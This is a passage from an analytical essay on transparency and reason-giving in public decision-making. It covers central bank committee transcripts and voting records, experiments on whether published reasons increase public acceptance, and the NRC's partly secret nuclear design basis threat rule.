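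Warsh recommended publishing the votes and a short explanation as soon as possible after each meeting. He also proposed eight meetings a year instead of twelve, because four weeks of data rarely change anyone's view of the economy. The Bank of England (2014) accepted his recommendations and went further by promising to publish the full minutes alongside the decision from August 2015. Under the old timetable, members could see how markets and newspapers had reacted before they finished writing their reasons. They now have to settle their explanation before the decision is published, which serves much the same purpose as the American rule against reasons invented for a lawsuit.

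The Bank also agreed to publish transcripts of the meetings at which the MPC decides policy, with an eight-year delay, starting with the March 2015 meeting. The Bank of England's *2015 Monetary Policy Committee documentation* is the first annual release. It includes the main staff briefings as well as the transcripts, with a few redactions for reasons such as legal confidentiality and security.

### What a split vote tells outsiders

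A split vote may help outsiders predict what a committee will do next. Suppose the MPC sets the interest rate at 5% by six votes to three, and the minority wanted 5.25%. The average of the nine votes is about 5.08%, slightly above the rate chosen. Petra Gerlach-Kristen found in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* (2004) that this gap helped to predict later changes in the rate. When dissenters wanted a higher rate than the majority, the committee tended to raise the rate afterwards.

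A likely explanation is that dissenters respond earlier to evidence that later persuades their colleagues. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, similarly said that members there sowed the seeds of a decision at one meeting and harvested them at the next. If so, a losing vote is useful to the public as well as to the dissenter's reputation. But Gerlach-Kristen's result is about predicting the committee's decisions, and a dissenter can predict those correctly while being wrong about the economy. The result also depends on a committee voting on the same number many times a year, so it doesn't carry over to a body that sets a safety threshold once and leaves it alone for five years.

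A voting record is less useful where members rarely vote against the chair. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006, ran its interest-rate committee under a strong norm of consensus. The economist Ellen Meade read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and found that members disagreed much more in discussion than in their votes. Outsiders know this only because the Fed had kept transcripts, though most of the speakers had not realised it was keeping them.

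### How the Fed's discussions became public

The Fed's interest-rate committee is the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). When full, it has 19 members: seven governors based in Washington and twelve presidents of regional Federal Reserve Banks. All of them take part in the discussion, but only twelve vote at any one time.

Staff had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Many members knew about the taping but believed no tapes or transcripts were kept. Staff recorded over the old tapes, but first they typed a nearly verbatim transcript and filed a copy. Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, was angry that the Fed was secretive in public while sensitive information leaked to the markets. He held hearings in the autumn of 1993. Most FOMC members learned about the transcripts on a conference call on 15 October, while the Fed was preparing for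 one of the hearings.

Greenspan was at first evasive with Gonzalez's committee. He argued that Fed policymakers tested half-formed ideas on each other, and that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Under political pressure, the Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay. In February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, though policymakers had expected this since late 1993.

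Economists call this a natural experiment because the committee did not choose the change and most members did not expect it. Members had spoken as if no outsider would ever read their words, but from November 1993 they knew that anyone could. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) uses the change to test two predictions about experts who care about their reputations: that they prepare more thoroughly because outsiders will see their work (the discipline effect), and that they avoid standing out in case they turn out to be wrong (the conformity effect).

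### Comparing junior with senior members

Both effects should be stronger for newcomers. In the standard economic model, observers give a new performance a weight of h / (H + h), where h is how clearly they can see the performance and H is how much they already know about the person. Publication raises h. If h rises from 1 to 2, the weight rises from 33% to 50% for a newcomer with an H of 2, but only from about 5% to 9% for a veteran with an H of 20. The newcomer therefore gains more from extra preparation. She is also less sure of her own ability, and theory predicts that people in that position will go along with the group, whereas experts who are confident of their ability may exaggerate their disagreements to look clever.

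Hansen and colleagues studied the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke, from 1989 to 1997. They measured experience as years spent working anywhere in the Fed, and estimated an equation that amounts to this:

*behaviour = the member's usual level + the level at that meeting + a × experience + b × experience after November 1993 + error*

The number b measures how much the effect of experience changed once members expected publication. The economy and economic fashions also changed during the 1990s, and the design is meant to account for this. If a recession made everyone talk differently, the change would be part of the level at that meeting and would not affect b.

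Some of their measures are simple counts of words, statements, questions and numerals. To measure content, they used a program that sorts vocabulary into topics, each a list of words with probabilities, and estimates how much of a member's speech belongs to each topic. If a member spends 30% of her time on an inflation topic in which "price" makes up 10% of the words, and the word never appears in her other topics, then under the model "price" should make up 3% of her words. With 40 topics, the economists could measure how widely a member ranged across topics and how closely she followed her colleagues. They also used Meade's record of who had objected to Greenspan's proposals to identify the topics associated with objecting, and from these estimated how likely each member was to go along with him.

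They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. Members first discuss the state of the economy, mostly by presenting prepared remarks. They then discuss policy and have to react to a proposal the chairman has just made. The table gives the changes as percentages of the average before November 1993. The columns for junior members show how much they changed relative to colleagues with 20 more years of experience. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

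| Measure | Economy: all members | Economy: junior relative to senior | Policy: all members | Policy: junior relative to senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | (+9.5) | (+0.5) | +29.9 | (+17.3) |
| Statements | (−10) | (−6.4) | −15.7 | −33.7 |
| Questions | (−2.5) | (−3.3) | −29.4 | −52.1 |
| Numerals | +53.2 | +48.1 | +44.6 | +77.8 |

In the policy discussion, members spoke less often but at greater length, and they asked fewer questions. Meetings became more scripted, much as Greenspan had predicted. But the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections and exaggerated the fall in how often members spoke across the committee as a whole.

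The evidence for discipline is that junior members used many more numbers than before, relative to their seniors. In the discussion of the economy, they also spent 24% more time on data-related topics, relative to senior members, and their choice of topics became less like the committee's average. Both changes suggest that they had gathered information of their own. In the policy discussion, by contrast, junior members made fewer statements, asked fewer questions and covered a narrower range of topics, and their estimated probability of going along with Greenspan rose by 3.5% relative to senior members.

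Some of these results are more reliable than others. Hansen and colleagues ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis on earlier meetings as if the disclosure had happened in October 1990. For numerals in the discussion of the economy, the fake disclosure produced a junior effect of 47.5%, almost as large as the real one. It was not statistically significant, and they attributed it to noise, but it weakens the evidence for the 48.1% in the table. The evidence for the 77.8% in the policy discussion is stronger, because the placebo effect there was in the opposite direction. The rise in conformity with Greenspan is small, and it loses statistical significance when the program sorts the words into 70 topics instead of 40.

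The fall in statements and questions is also hard to attribute to one cause. Nervous members might say less, and members who arrive with long prepared speeches will make fewer separate remarks.

### Why the authors judge discipline stronger

Discipline should make a junior member's remarks more informative, while conformity should make them less so. To find the net effect, Hansen and colleagues measured influence, reasoning that when a member says something useful, other members will take up the same topics. Their score works like an academic citation count that gives more weight to citations from influential authors. One version compares a member's topics in the economic discussion with everyone's topics in the policy discussion that follows. Another compares policy discussions at successive meetings.

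Junior members became more influential relative to senior ones after 1993. Within a meeting, their influence on the whole committee rose by 1.8% to 6.7%, depending on the measure of similarity. From one meeting to the next, their influence on Greenspan, who largely decided policy, rose by 1.6% to 12.4%. The economists concluded that the extra information outweighed what members held back. In an earlier summary for VoxEU, they said transparency appeared to have been beneficial "in spite of creating a more sterile debate".

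This is a reasonable reading, but the influence score may not cleanly separate the two effects. If a committee returns to similar topics at each meeting, what a junior member says when she copies her colleagues will also resemble what they say at the next meeting, and the score could count her conformity as influence. The comparison within a meeting is less prone to this problem, since junior members' topics in the economic discussion had become less like everyone else's, but it gives weaker results for influence on Greenspan.

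Comparing junior with senior members cannot reveal a loss that all members shared. If the whole committee stopped thinking aloud, that would show up in the figures for all members, which the economists consider unreliable as evidence about reputations. They also acknowledge that greater influence for newcomers does not prove that American monetary policy improved. Their results are good evidence that publication made junior members prepare differently, but weaker evidence that the committee as a whole benefited.

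### Evidence that members objected less

Meade and David Stasavage had already studied the same event in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) and found that members were less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman once they expected publication. They compared the years before and after 1993, so other changes at that time could have contributed. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's measure of voiced dissent in their own comparison, junior members again seemed to object less than senior ones, but the result was not statistically significant. Hansen and colleagues' own estimate of how often members went along with Greenspan also did not change significantly in a simple before-and-after comparison. Most of these results point towards less dissent, but the size of the fall depends heavily on the method.

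Formal votes show a sharper change, though only among the governors. *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* (Calomiris and Mamaysky, 2020) reports counts by Daniel Thornton and David Wheelock. Between 1957 and 2013, the regional presidents dissented 241 times and the governors 208 times. Of the 76 dissents from 1994 onwards, 72 came from presidents. Dissents by governors therefore fell from about five and a half a year before 1994 to one every five years afterwards, while dissents by presidents fell from about four and a half a year to a little under four.

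Calomiris and Mamaysky believe that governors now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. This is plausible, since governors work in the same buildings. Meyer recalled that the chairman used to visit each governor's office in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. If Calomiris and Mamaysky are right, disclosure moved the argument into unrecorded conversations. But publishing the transcripts can hardly be the whole explanation, because presidents faced the same publicity and kept dissenting. Warsh mentions a calmer economy and changes in the Fed's leadership as other possible causes, and considers counting votes far too crude a test. He nevertheless judged, from his own time on the committee and the academic evidence, that the transcripts had contributed to weaker deliberation and more prepared speeches.

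Cannon (2015), as summarised by Calomiris and Mamaysky, also finds a larger change among governors. The tone of presidents' remarks predicted the state of the economy well in advance both before and after 1993, but for governors the relationship between tone and the economy reversed after that year. This is compatible with the results of Hansen and colleagues, which became stronger when they left the governors out, because Cannon compares governors with presidents and they compare junior people with senior ones. Governors may have changed as a group for reasons that had little to do with experience, such as Greenspan's growing dominance or President Clinton's appointment of more academic economists.

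Laboratory experiments avoid these historical complications. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018), Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes gave committee members private information of varying accuracy and had them deliberate and then vote. Members had an incentive to appear well informed. They varied how much of the process outsiders could see, from nothing to both the discussion and the votes. Transparency made committees worse at pooling what their members knew, both in discussion and in voting, although members revealed more than the theory predicted.

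This experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything from the FOMC, but it can measure only the harm from conformity, not the benefit of discipline, which is the main benefit the FOMC study reports. The experimenters gave participants their information, so nobody could respond to publicity by preparing more.

### Reappointment and the length of terms

Members who want another term have a particular reason to worry about how they look. Hans Gersbach and Volker Hahn modelled this in *Should the Individual Voting Records of Central Bankers Be Published?* (2008). In their model, the public does not know which central bankers are competent, and less competent ones want to keep their jobs. If the bank publishes individual votes, these members vote to look competent, even when another vote would be better for the economy. Publication also helps the government decide whom to reappoint,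 which improves later decisions, but in the model the early harm always outweighs this gain.

The natural solution is to keep the votes public but rule out reappointment. The Governor of the Bank of England serves a single eight-year term, so nobody can offer him a second in return for a convenient vote. Other members of the MPC have less protection, because deputy governors can serve two five-year terms and outside members two three-year terms. The Chancellor decides whether to give an outside member a second term, and can see every vote she cast in her first.

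Whether a term is renewable matters more than how long it lasts. Anne Sibert, whose work on committee design Warsh cites, suggests short terms, published votes and members from outside the bank as remedies for groupthink. Short terms are compatible with the reply to Gersbach and Hahn if members cannot be reappointed.

The Fed's experience is a reason not to rely on long terms alone. Governors, rather than presidents, almost stopped dissenting, though presidents might seem to have more reason to be timid. A full term for a governor is 14 years, although most governors serve out the remainder of somebody else's. Presidents serve five years, and the governors must approve their appointments. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St Louis Fed, thought that "a young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" would moderate his opposition to the governors. But members who are protected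 from dismissal may still want to get on with a powerful chairman who works nearby, and members of any committee may want a good job afterwards. A single term answers Gersbach and Hahn's specific objection but does not remove every pressure to conform.

Delaying publication can also help, but only with transcripts. Outside members of the MPC serve for at most six years, so an eight-year delay ensures that no transcript appears while they are still hoping for another term. Votes published after the same delay would be almost useless to anyone trying to predict interest rates.

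### Publishing reasons without the discussion

The arguments for publishing reasons and votes do not automatically apply to deliberation. Members give their reasons and votes once discussion is finished, and can prepare them knowing that the public will read them. While deliberating, they also ask questions that may sound ignorant and make suggestions that they drop a minute later. Warsh expected that if MPC meetings were broadcast live, members would read out cautious scripts or play to the cameras, and the real discussion would move to private meetings beforehand.

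Warsh listened to recordings of MPC meetings and found that the committee already separated deliberating from explaining votes. On the first day members tested explanations of the data, interrupted each other and readily accepted criticism. On the second day each member explained and defended a vote, often using selected evidence. He recommended that the Bank transcribe the second day and publish the transcript after five to ten years, but neither record nor transcribe the first. Hansen and colleagues reach the same view. By the second day members have done their thinking, so publication can improve their preparation without doing much harm.

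How safe a discussion is to publish depends on whether people are presenting a settled view or still forming one, and not simply on whether they are discussing evidence or policy. At the Fed, members conformed in the policy discussion because they were reacting to the chairman on the spot. At the Bank, the discussion of the economy was the spontaneous part. A committee can arrange its meetings to keep settled views separate from those still being formed.

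If the Bank keeps no recording of the private first day, historians will never be able to check whether the minutes were fair. Warsh tried to limit this loss by recommending fuller minutes, which would work like a gist by setting out the competing explanations and how much weight members gave them. A Treasury official also attends the meetings, and since 2013 the Bank's non-executive directors have had the right to observe them and read the papers. Neither is fully independent of the institutions involved, but the public does not depend only on the word of the nine members. The European Central Bank, which has its own dispute with Germany's constitutional court over reasons, was far more closed until 2015. It published no minutes of its meetings and kept its internal ones secret for 30 years.

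Calomiris and Mamaysky think the debate pays too much attention to documents. In their view, a central bank is accountable only if it announces a strategy for responding to economic data, so that others can check whether it follows it. They allow for emergencies and for revising the strategy openly. Without an announced strategy, they argue, officials can publish thousands of pages and still explain away any decision. Their complaint fits Schauer's point that a reason commits the person who gives it. A six-to-three vote shows that members disagreed, but not what evidence would change the majority's mind. A published strategy could show that without disclosing any of the discussion. Such a strategy would be harder to write for a body that faces new kinds of risk than for one that has decades of data on inflation and employment.

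How much the Bank discloses about its committees' work depends on the subject. One of its other committees supervises individual banks and insurers, using confidential information about each firm. Another, the Financial Policy Committee, looks for threats to the whole financial system. Warsh advised against extending the MPC's use of transcripts to the first, and thought it too early to decide about the second. Both work by consensus, so there are normally no split votes to publish, and both discuss facts about particular firms that could cause harm if they leaked. The Bank's secret emergency lending to two large banks, RBS and HBOS, peaked at £61.6 billion in October 2008, and the Bank did not reveal this until November 2009. The Bank says that by 2014 its practice was to tell the House of Commons Treasury Committee or its chairman about such lending in confidence.

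Transcripts of the Financial Policy Committee's meetings would also be harder to judge than the MPC's. The MPC's inflation forecasts can be checked within a few years, so readers of an old transcript can see who was right. The Financial Policy Committee guards against rare disasters, and if its members do their job well, most of what they feared will never happen, so readers could not easily tell a sensible precaution from an unnecessary one. Warsh suggested that the Bank keep good archives of the committee's work and reconsider publication in three to five years.

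## Experiments on whether reasons make people accept decisions

The studies of central banks measured how committee members behave when outsiders can read what they said. Other researchers have studied the outsiders, mostly through experiments. De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010) point out in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* that people who design institutions often choose open procedures because they assume openness makes the public see decisions as more legitimate. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had a similar idea nearly two centuries ago. In a passage Stiglitz quotes, he wrote that "suspicion always attaches to mystery" and expected that if governors trusted the public, the public would trust them even more in return.

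Most of the experiments use vignettes, short stories that researchers give to randomly assigned groups in slightly different versions. One group might read that a school has banned phones, while another also reads why. Because chance decides who reads which version, any sizeable difference in the groups' answers probably comes from the text. The answers measure legitimacy only in the sense of whether people in fact accept a decision or trust the body that made it.

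### Openness about reasons and openness about meetings

Researchers distinguish openness of rationale, which means publishing the reasons and facts behind a decision, from openness of process, which means showing how the body reached it. A body can show its process by announcing the steps beforehand, publishing minutes afterwards, or letting people watch, as Britain's Food Standards Agency does by broadcasting committee meetings.

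Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam compared the two kinds of openness in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014). Their participants read about a school adopting new rules of conduct. Some read the reasons for the rules, and others read about the deliberations. Reading the reasons made people more willing to accept the decision, but reading about the deliberations did not. The researchers concluded that decision-makers can gain legitimacy without "fishbowl" openness by meeting behind closed doors and carefully justifying the result afterwards. De Fine Licht's dissertation, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?* (2014), drew on five such experiments and likewise found that justifications could work as well as more demanding kinds of openness, or even better.

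Warsh had advised the Bank of England to explain its votes but keep its exploratory discussion private, in order to protect that discussion. These experiments suggest that keeping it private might not bother the public much. But a 2018 experiment by Gregory Porumbescu and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen found that information about procedure increased people's trust in their local government. The effect may depend on how the procedure looks, since an orderly hearing probably makes a better impression than a quarrel.

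De Fine Licht lists four ways in which openness might earn trust: it may lead to better decisions, seem fairer than secrecy, help people understand decisions, or make them feel that officials are accountable. Vignettes also cannot test the first of these, because every group reads about the same decision. If publicity makes officials prepare more carefully, as it seems to have done with junior members at the Fed, the benefit would take years to appear.

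### Regulators, schools and algorithms

*Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, 2019) tested whether openness about regulators' decisions increases trust among 1,546 Dutch adults. Each participant read about the Dutch financial markets authority, health care inspectorate or education inspectorate. A control group read only a general description of the regulator. The others read that the regulator had given an organisation that broke the rules a year to improve, and had then imposed a heavy penalty. Of these, one group learned nothing more about the penalty, a second learned how the regulator had decided, a third learned why, and a fourth learned both. The stated reason was to protect vulnerable customers, patients or pupils. All participants then rated the regulator's competence, good intentions and honesty.

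People who had read about the decisions trusted the regulator slightly more than the control group did. The differences between the five groups accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust. Across the three regulators, explaining the penalty made no detectable difference to trust compared with the other kinds of disclosure, including saying only that the regulator had imposed it.

Even the small effect is hard to attribute to openness. The control group did not read about the regulator doing anything, so the other groups may simply have approved of a regulator that was patient at first and firm later. The first story also explained that the regulator was lenient because an immediate penalty might ruin the organisation and harm its clients and staff. Even the group that got no explanation of the penalty had therefore already read one justification from the regulator. Three of the six researchers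 worked for the regulators in the study.

The education inspectorate was an exception, because people who learned its reasons trusted it more than those who got other information. Participants judged its penalty, a fine that would reduce a school's budget and could hurt the pupils, the most difficult of the three decisions. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues had expected reasons to help because people look harder at the arguments for a conclusion they dislike. That could explain why reasons mattered most for the penalty that was hardest to like, but they had predicted the effect for all three regulators and found it for only one. For the financial regulator, no kind of disclosure had a significant effect. Only 28% of participants had a reasonable idea of what it did, compared with more than half for each of the others, and the researchers suggest that a technical field may be harder to make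 accessible to the public.

Recent experiments have found more benefit from giving reasons. *Building trust in governmental and educational authorities in adolescence*, from the European Association for Research on Adolescence, describes one with 2,383 people aged 11 to 19 in Germany, Italy, Czechia and Serbia. In the school scenario, the management banned phones after several cases of cyberbullying. The researchers varied whether the authority listened to citizens or experts, whether it explained its decision and whether it acted predictably. Being heard and being given reasons had the strongest effects on trust, both for schools and for national governments. But much of the favourable evidence on reasons comes from scenarios about schools, which participants know at first hand. Few people are as familiar with rules on bank capital or laboratory safety.

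*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* tests a distinction close to the one between evidence and rationale. Participants read about an algorithm that had refused someone a visa or flagged someone for welfare fraud. The experiment separated giving outsiders access to the algorithm from explaining its decision, and the explanation did more for trust. That makes sense, since few people can read an algorithm, but an expert critic would need access to find a mistake.

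### Getting the outcome one wants

People's acceptance of a decision depends more on whether they like it than on whether they are given reasons for it. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, used 28 Swedish experiments to compare the effects of liking a decision and of the procedure behind it. They varied who made the decision and how, but not whether anyone gave reasons, so their results bear on reason-giving only indirectly, by indicating how much any feature of a procedure is likely to achieve.

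In a typical vignette experiment, participants said whether they wanted to ban religious symbols, such as veils and crucifixes, from local schools. They then read that politicians, expert administrators or voters in a referendum had decided for or against a ban. In other experiments, the researchers gave each school class about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and randomly chose the procedure for deciding. Afterwards, participants rated how fair the procedure had been and how willing they were "to accept and comply with the decision".

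Getting the preferred outcome generally affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. The gap was wider among the 312 adults, recruited from travellers at Gothenburg's main station, who read that either a referendum or experts had decided about religious symbols. Esaiasson and colleagues estimated the effect of each influence by adding together two routes. One runs through how fair people think the procedure was, and the other goes directly to acceptance:

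*referendum instead of experts: 0.285 × 0.378 − 0.011 = 0.097*

*preferred outcome instead of the other: 0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323 = 0.397*

In each line, the first number is the effect on perceived fairness, 0.378 is the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance, and the last number before the equals sign is the direct effect on acceptance. Winning therefore mattered about four times as much as having a referendum. The 0.196 also means that winners thought the same procedure fairer than losers did, so a survey that asks whether a decision was fair partly measures who won.

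Only three of the eight experiments that compared a direct vote with a decision by experts found that the vote made people significantly more willing to accept the result. It rarely made any difference whether experts or elected politicians decided. Lawyers who worry about unelected rule-makers may therefore care more about who decides than the public does, although most participants were high-school students and the decisions were local.

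Esaiasson and colleagues also cite evidence that procedure matters least to people with strong moral convictions about the outcome. In surveys in Switzerland and the United States, Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist found that procedure made no difference when the issue was important to those affected. This finding seems to conflict with the Dutch result on schools, where reasons helped with the most difficult decision. Perhaps a good reason can persuade someone who is uneasy about a fine but not someone who thinks the decision is wrong in principle, though neither set of experiments tests this.

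### When the reason is a price on a life

De Fine Licht ran a separate experiment to test whether the effect of openness depends on what is being decided. It had more than 1,000 participants and compared routine trade-offs with "taboo" ones, in which officials weigh something that people regard as beyond price, such as a human life, against other goods. The Business of Government (2014), in a summary for public managers, reports that the benefits of openness varied and that it may do little for people's trust in government. De Fine Licht concludes from the dissertation's experiments as a whole that openness can even reduce legitimacy, most notably in decisions about life and death.

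Suppose a health authority declines to fund a drug that would save ten lives a year because spending the same money on screening would save 30. Most people will probably approve if the authority announces only that it will fund screening. If it also publishes the comparison, they learn that officials chose to let ten patients die. The full explanation is better by every standard a court would apply, but it may make people less willing to accept the decision.

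Many safety rules involve a trade-off of this kind, as the seat-belt standard did. A body that wanted only acceptance would therefore have a motive to hide how much harm it judges tolerable, which determines where it sets the limit. On Mashaw's argument, that judgement is part of what the body owes people, whether or not they like it.

### Reasons with nothing in them

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, reports the best-known experiment on empty reasons. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, and some also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". Others heard "because I have to make copies", which has the form of a reason but explains nothing, since everyone who uses a photocopier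 has to make copies. The request counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person and large if she had more.

| Reason given | Agreed to the small request | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues inferred that people respond automatically to the form of an explanation when little is at stake, and consider its content when the request would inconvenience them.

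Only about 15 people heard each version of the small request, so a few different answers would have changed the percentages noticeably. In a partial replication published in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that the content of the reason mattered even for small favours. People were less willing to give way when the reason was something the asker could control, such as not wanting to wait, than when it was something she could not. People may pay more attention to reasons than Langer and colleagues thought. But Folkes's result does not show that they notice when a reason is empty, because every reason she tested gave them something to judge.

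Letting someone use a photocopier is also very different from accepting a regulation, but the two can usefully be compared by how much they burden the person deciding. A safety threshold for a laboratory or a power station places no noticeable burden on most citizens, so for them it resembles the small request to use the photocopier, and they may be satisfied with anything that sounds like an explanation. For the companies that must comply, it resembles the large request, and they will read the explanation closely.

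### Acceptance is not a test of the reasons

These experiments are good evidence of whether a particular text makes people more or less willing to accept a decision, but weaker evidence of how long the effect lasts, since participants usually answer within minutes and never hear from the decision's opponents. They also do not test Stiglitz's claim that procedures create trust because courts enforce them, as neither the Dutch nor the Swedish experiments varied whether a judge could overturn the decision. Stiglitz observes that American agencies are more expert than ever, yet people are more anxious about their power, and suggests that weaker procedures might be one cause. That is a reason to doubt that expertise alone earns trust, but many other things changed over the same period.

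Experiments of this kind can measure whether reasons persuade people, but not whether a body has a right to rule. Even if 90% of participants accept a regulator's decision after reading its reasons, the regulator may have failed to examine the evidence or acted outside its powers, and the other 10% may have no duty to obey.

If people also accept decisions backed by weak reasons, their acceptance doesn't show that the reasons were good. Officials who treat it as proof would have little incentive to replace a convenient phrase with an analysis. Robert MacCoun, whom Esaiasson and colleagues cite, warned that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". The seat-belt agency's appeal to "substantial uncertainty" might well have satisfied survey participants who knew nothing about airbags. It failed in court because the justices could compare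 it with the agency's own evidence.

The Dutch experiment and the 2014 school experiment compared giving reasons with giving none, but neither compared sound reasons with unsound ones. A more useful experiment would vary the quality of the reasons and let half the participants read a reply from an informed critic. If unsound reasons lost support only among participants who read the reply, public acceptance would help test whether reasons are sound, but only where critics can see enough of the evidence to write a reply.

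## The design basis threat: a nuclear security rule with secret particulars

The owners of US nuclear power plants must be able to repel an attack whose general form is public but whose size and weapons are secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency headed by five commissioners, defines that attack and calls it the design basis threat. Its public regulations have described the attackers in general terms since 1979, and plants must defend against them "with high assurance". Owners hire private guards and write security plans for the NRC to approve. Plants also undergo mock attacks, in which a trained team tries to reach equipment whose loss could release radioactive material.

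The design basis threat is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) assessment of what plants must be ready for "to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety", according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It is not the worst attack anyone could imagine. A regulation from 1967, when officials feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, excused plants from defending themselves against an "enemy of the United States". The NRC therefore has to decide how strong an attacker can be before stopping him becomes the government's job. That decision depends on what private companies can fairly be asked to do as well as on evidence about terrorists.

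### A public regulation and restricted documents

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC consulted other government bodies and the nuclear industry, and on 29 April 2003 it ordered plants to prepare for a stronger threat. The details were restricted as safeguards information, a category for security information that could help an attacker. The advocacy group Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian nuclear safety group, sued the NRC for revising the rule without the proper procedure. Public Citizen says the case became moot when the NRC agreed to hold a public rulemaking.

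The final rule, the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), splits the description of the threat between a public regulation and restricted documents. The regulation, section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the general attributes. It describes well-trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed", may have an insider's help and may come in one group or several. It also covers vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyber attacks. The number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bombs are in "adversary characteristics documents", which the NRC shows only to cleared people who need to know.

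This arrangement lets the NRC respond quickly to new intelligence. Its staff review the terrorist threat twice a year, and the NRC can revise the restricted documents without a new rulemaking if the changes fit the public wording. Broad wording leaves more room for such changes. The NRC deleted the phrases "several persons" and "small group" from the old regulation as too subjective, and changed a clause on weapons from "up to and including" certain types to "including" them. The new text gives more detail than the old on how attackers might operate, but less on how many there might be.

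### Commenting without the numbers

In August 2005 Congress told the NRC to revise the design basis threat by rulemaking and to consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks and threats from the air. The NRC had 18 months to finish, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). The NRC published its proposal, *Design Basis Threat* (2005), that November and received 919 comments, nearly all from individuals. In the final rule, the NRC responds to the comments by topic, and after most responses it states whether it agrees and what it will do.

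Some comments changed the public text. The NRC added cyber attacks after a commenter raised the danger to plants' computers. Others objected that the proposed phrase "one or more teams" would let a plant prepare for a single team and ignore the possibility of several. The NRC's voting record, *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007), includes pages of a draft in which the staff rejected this criticism and kept the phrase. In the published rule, the NRC did not fully admit that the phrase was ambiguous, but replaced it with a list of the ways a force might attack and required plants to prepare for each. The commenters could find this fault without secret information because it was in the public wording.

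They could do much less about the numbers. Several wanted plants to prepare for a force comparable to the 19 hijackers of 2001. The NRC replied that its staff had studied the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, looked separately at attacks on protected sites, and consulted law enforcement and intelligence agencies. It also noted that official reports differed over whether the hijackings were one attack or four. The method sounds sensible, but a reader who knows neither the data nor the resulting number cannot tell whether the method supports it.

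Some commenters called this a secret rulemaking, arguing that they could not comment properly without seeing the documents that contained the rule's technical basis. The NRC answered that section 73.1 contains everything plants must legally do, that the restricted documents are only guidance, and that people could suggest numbers without knowing the current ones. The NRC was right about the documents' legal status but understated their practical importance. According to GAO, the mock attackers who test a plant use the specific numbers and weapons in the restricted version. No owner could design a defence from the public text alone. The NRC's better argument was that publishing the particulars could make the defences useless.

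The commenters also objected that the industry had seen the drafts. The NRC had shown them to plant owners and their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, before the comment period ended, and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois. It said that these parties had clearance and a need to know, and that its purpose in sharing the drafts was not to get comments on the rule. The staff's version of this answer, preserved in the voting record, also said that the NRC wanted "specific comments" on the restricted documents and that its timing had "admittedly caused some confusion". The published answer includes neither statement. Plant owners have to know what they must defend against, but they also pay for the defences, so the group with the fullest access had a financial interest in the rule defining a weaker threat.

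### The refusal to include air attack

In about 820 of the comments, people asked the NRC to consider protecting reactors from aircraft with "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, had proposed them in a 2004 petition. The NRC refused to add air attack to the design basis threat. It reasoned that actively stopping an aircraft takes military weapons, which private guards are not allowed to have, and is the job of the armed forces and the aviation authorities. In correspondence with Congress, NRC (2007) called such a defence "beyond the legal and practical capabilities of private security forces".

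That is a good reason not to give guards anti-aircraft missiles, but it does not apply to a steel shield, which is not a weapon. The NRC rejected the shields on the ground that plants had already done enough to limit the damage from a crash. It relied on engineering studies of a limited number of plants, which found that an aircraft was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. The public could read a summary of the studies, which is a gist in the sense used earlier, but not the studies themselves.

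Commissioner Edward McGaffigan gave further reasons with his vote. He thought that shields did not belong in a rule about attackers and would add "almost no additional protection at exorbitant cost". The mention of cost is awkward because the law does not allow the NRC to consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate, and the NRC said in the final rule that it had not. McGaffigan's main argument does not depend on cost, since a shield that adds almost no protection is unnecessary whatever it costs. But without the studies, outsiders could not check whether shields would add so little.

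The NRC dealt with aircraft separately for new reactors. In April 2007 it decided to treat the impact of a large airliner as an event beyond the design basis, according to *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2007), a memorandum from its secretary. By 2011 it was applying aircraft-impact requirements to a new design, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Chairman Jaczko voted to approve (*Chairman Jaczko's Comments on SECY-11-0106*). These requirements cover reactor design, so they do not make air attack part of the threat that guards must repel.

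### *Public Citizen v. NRC*

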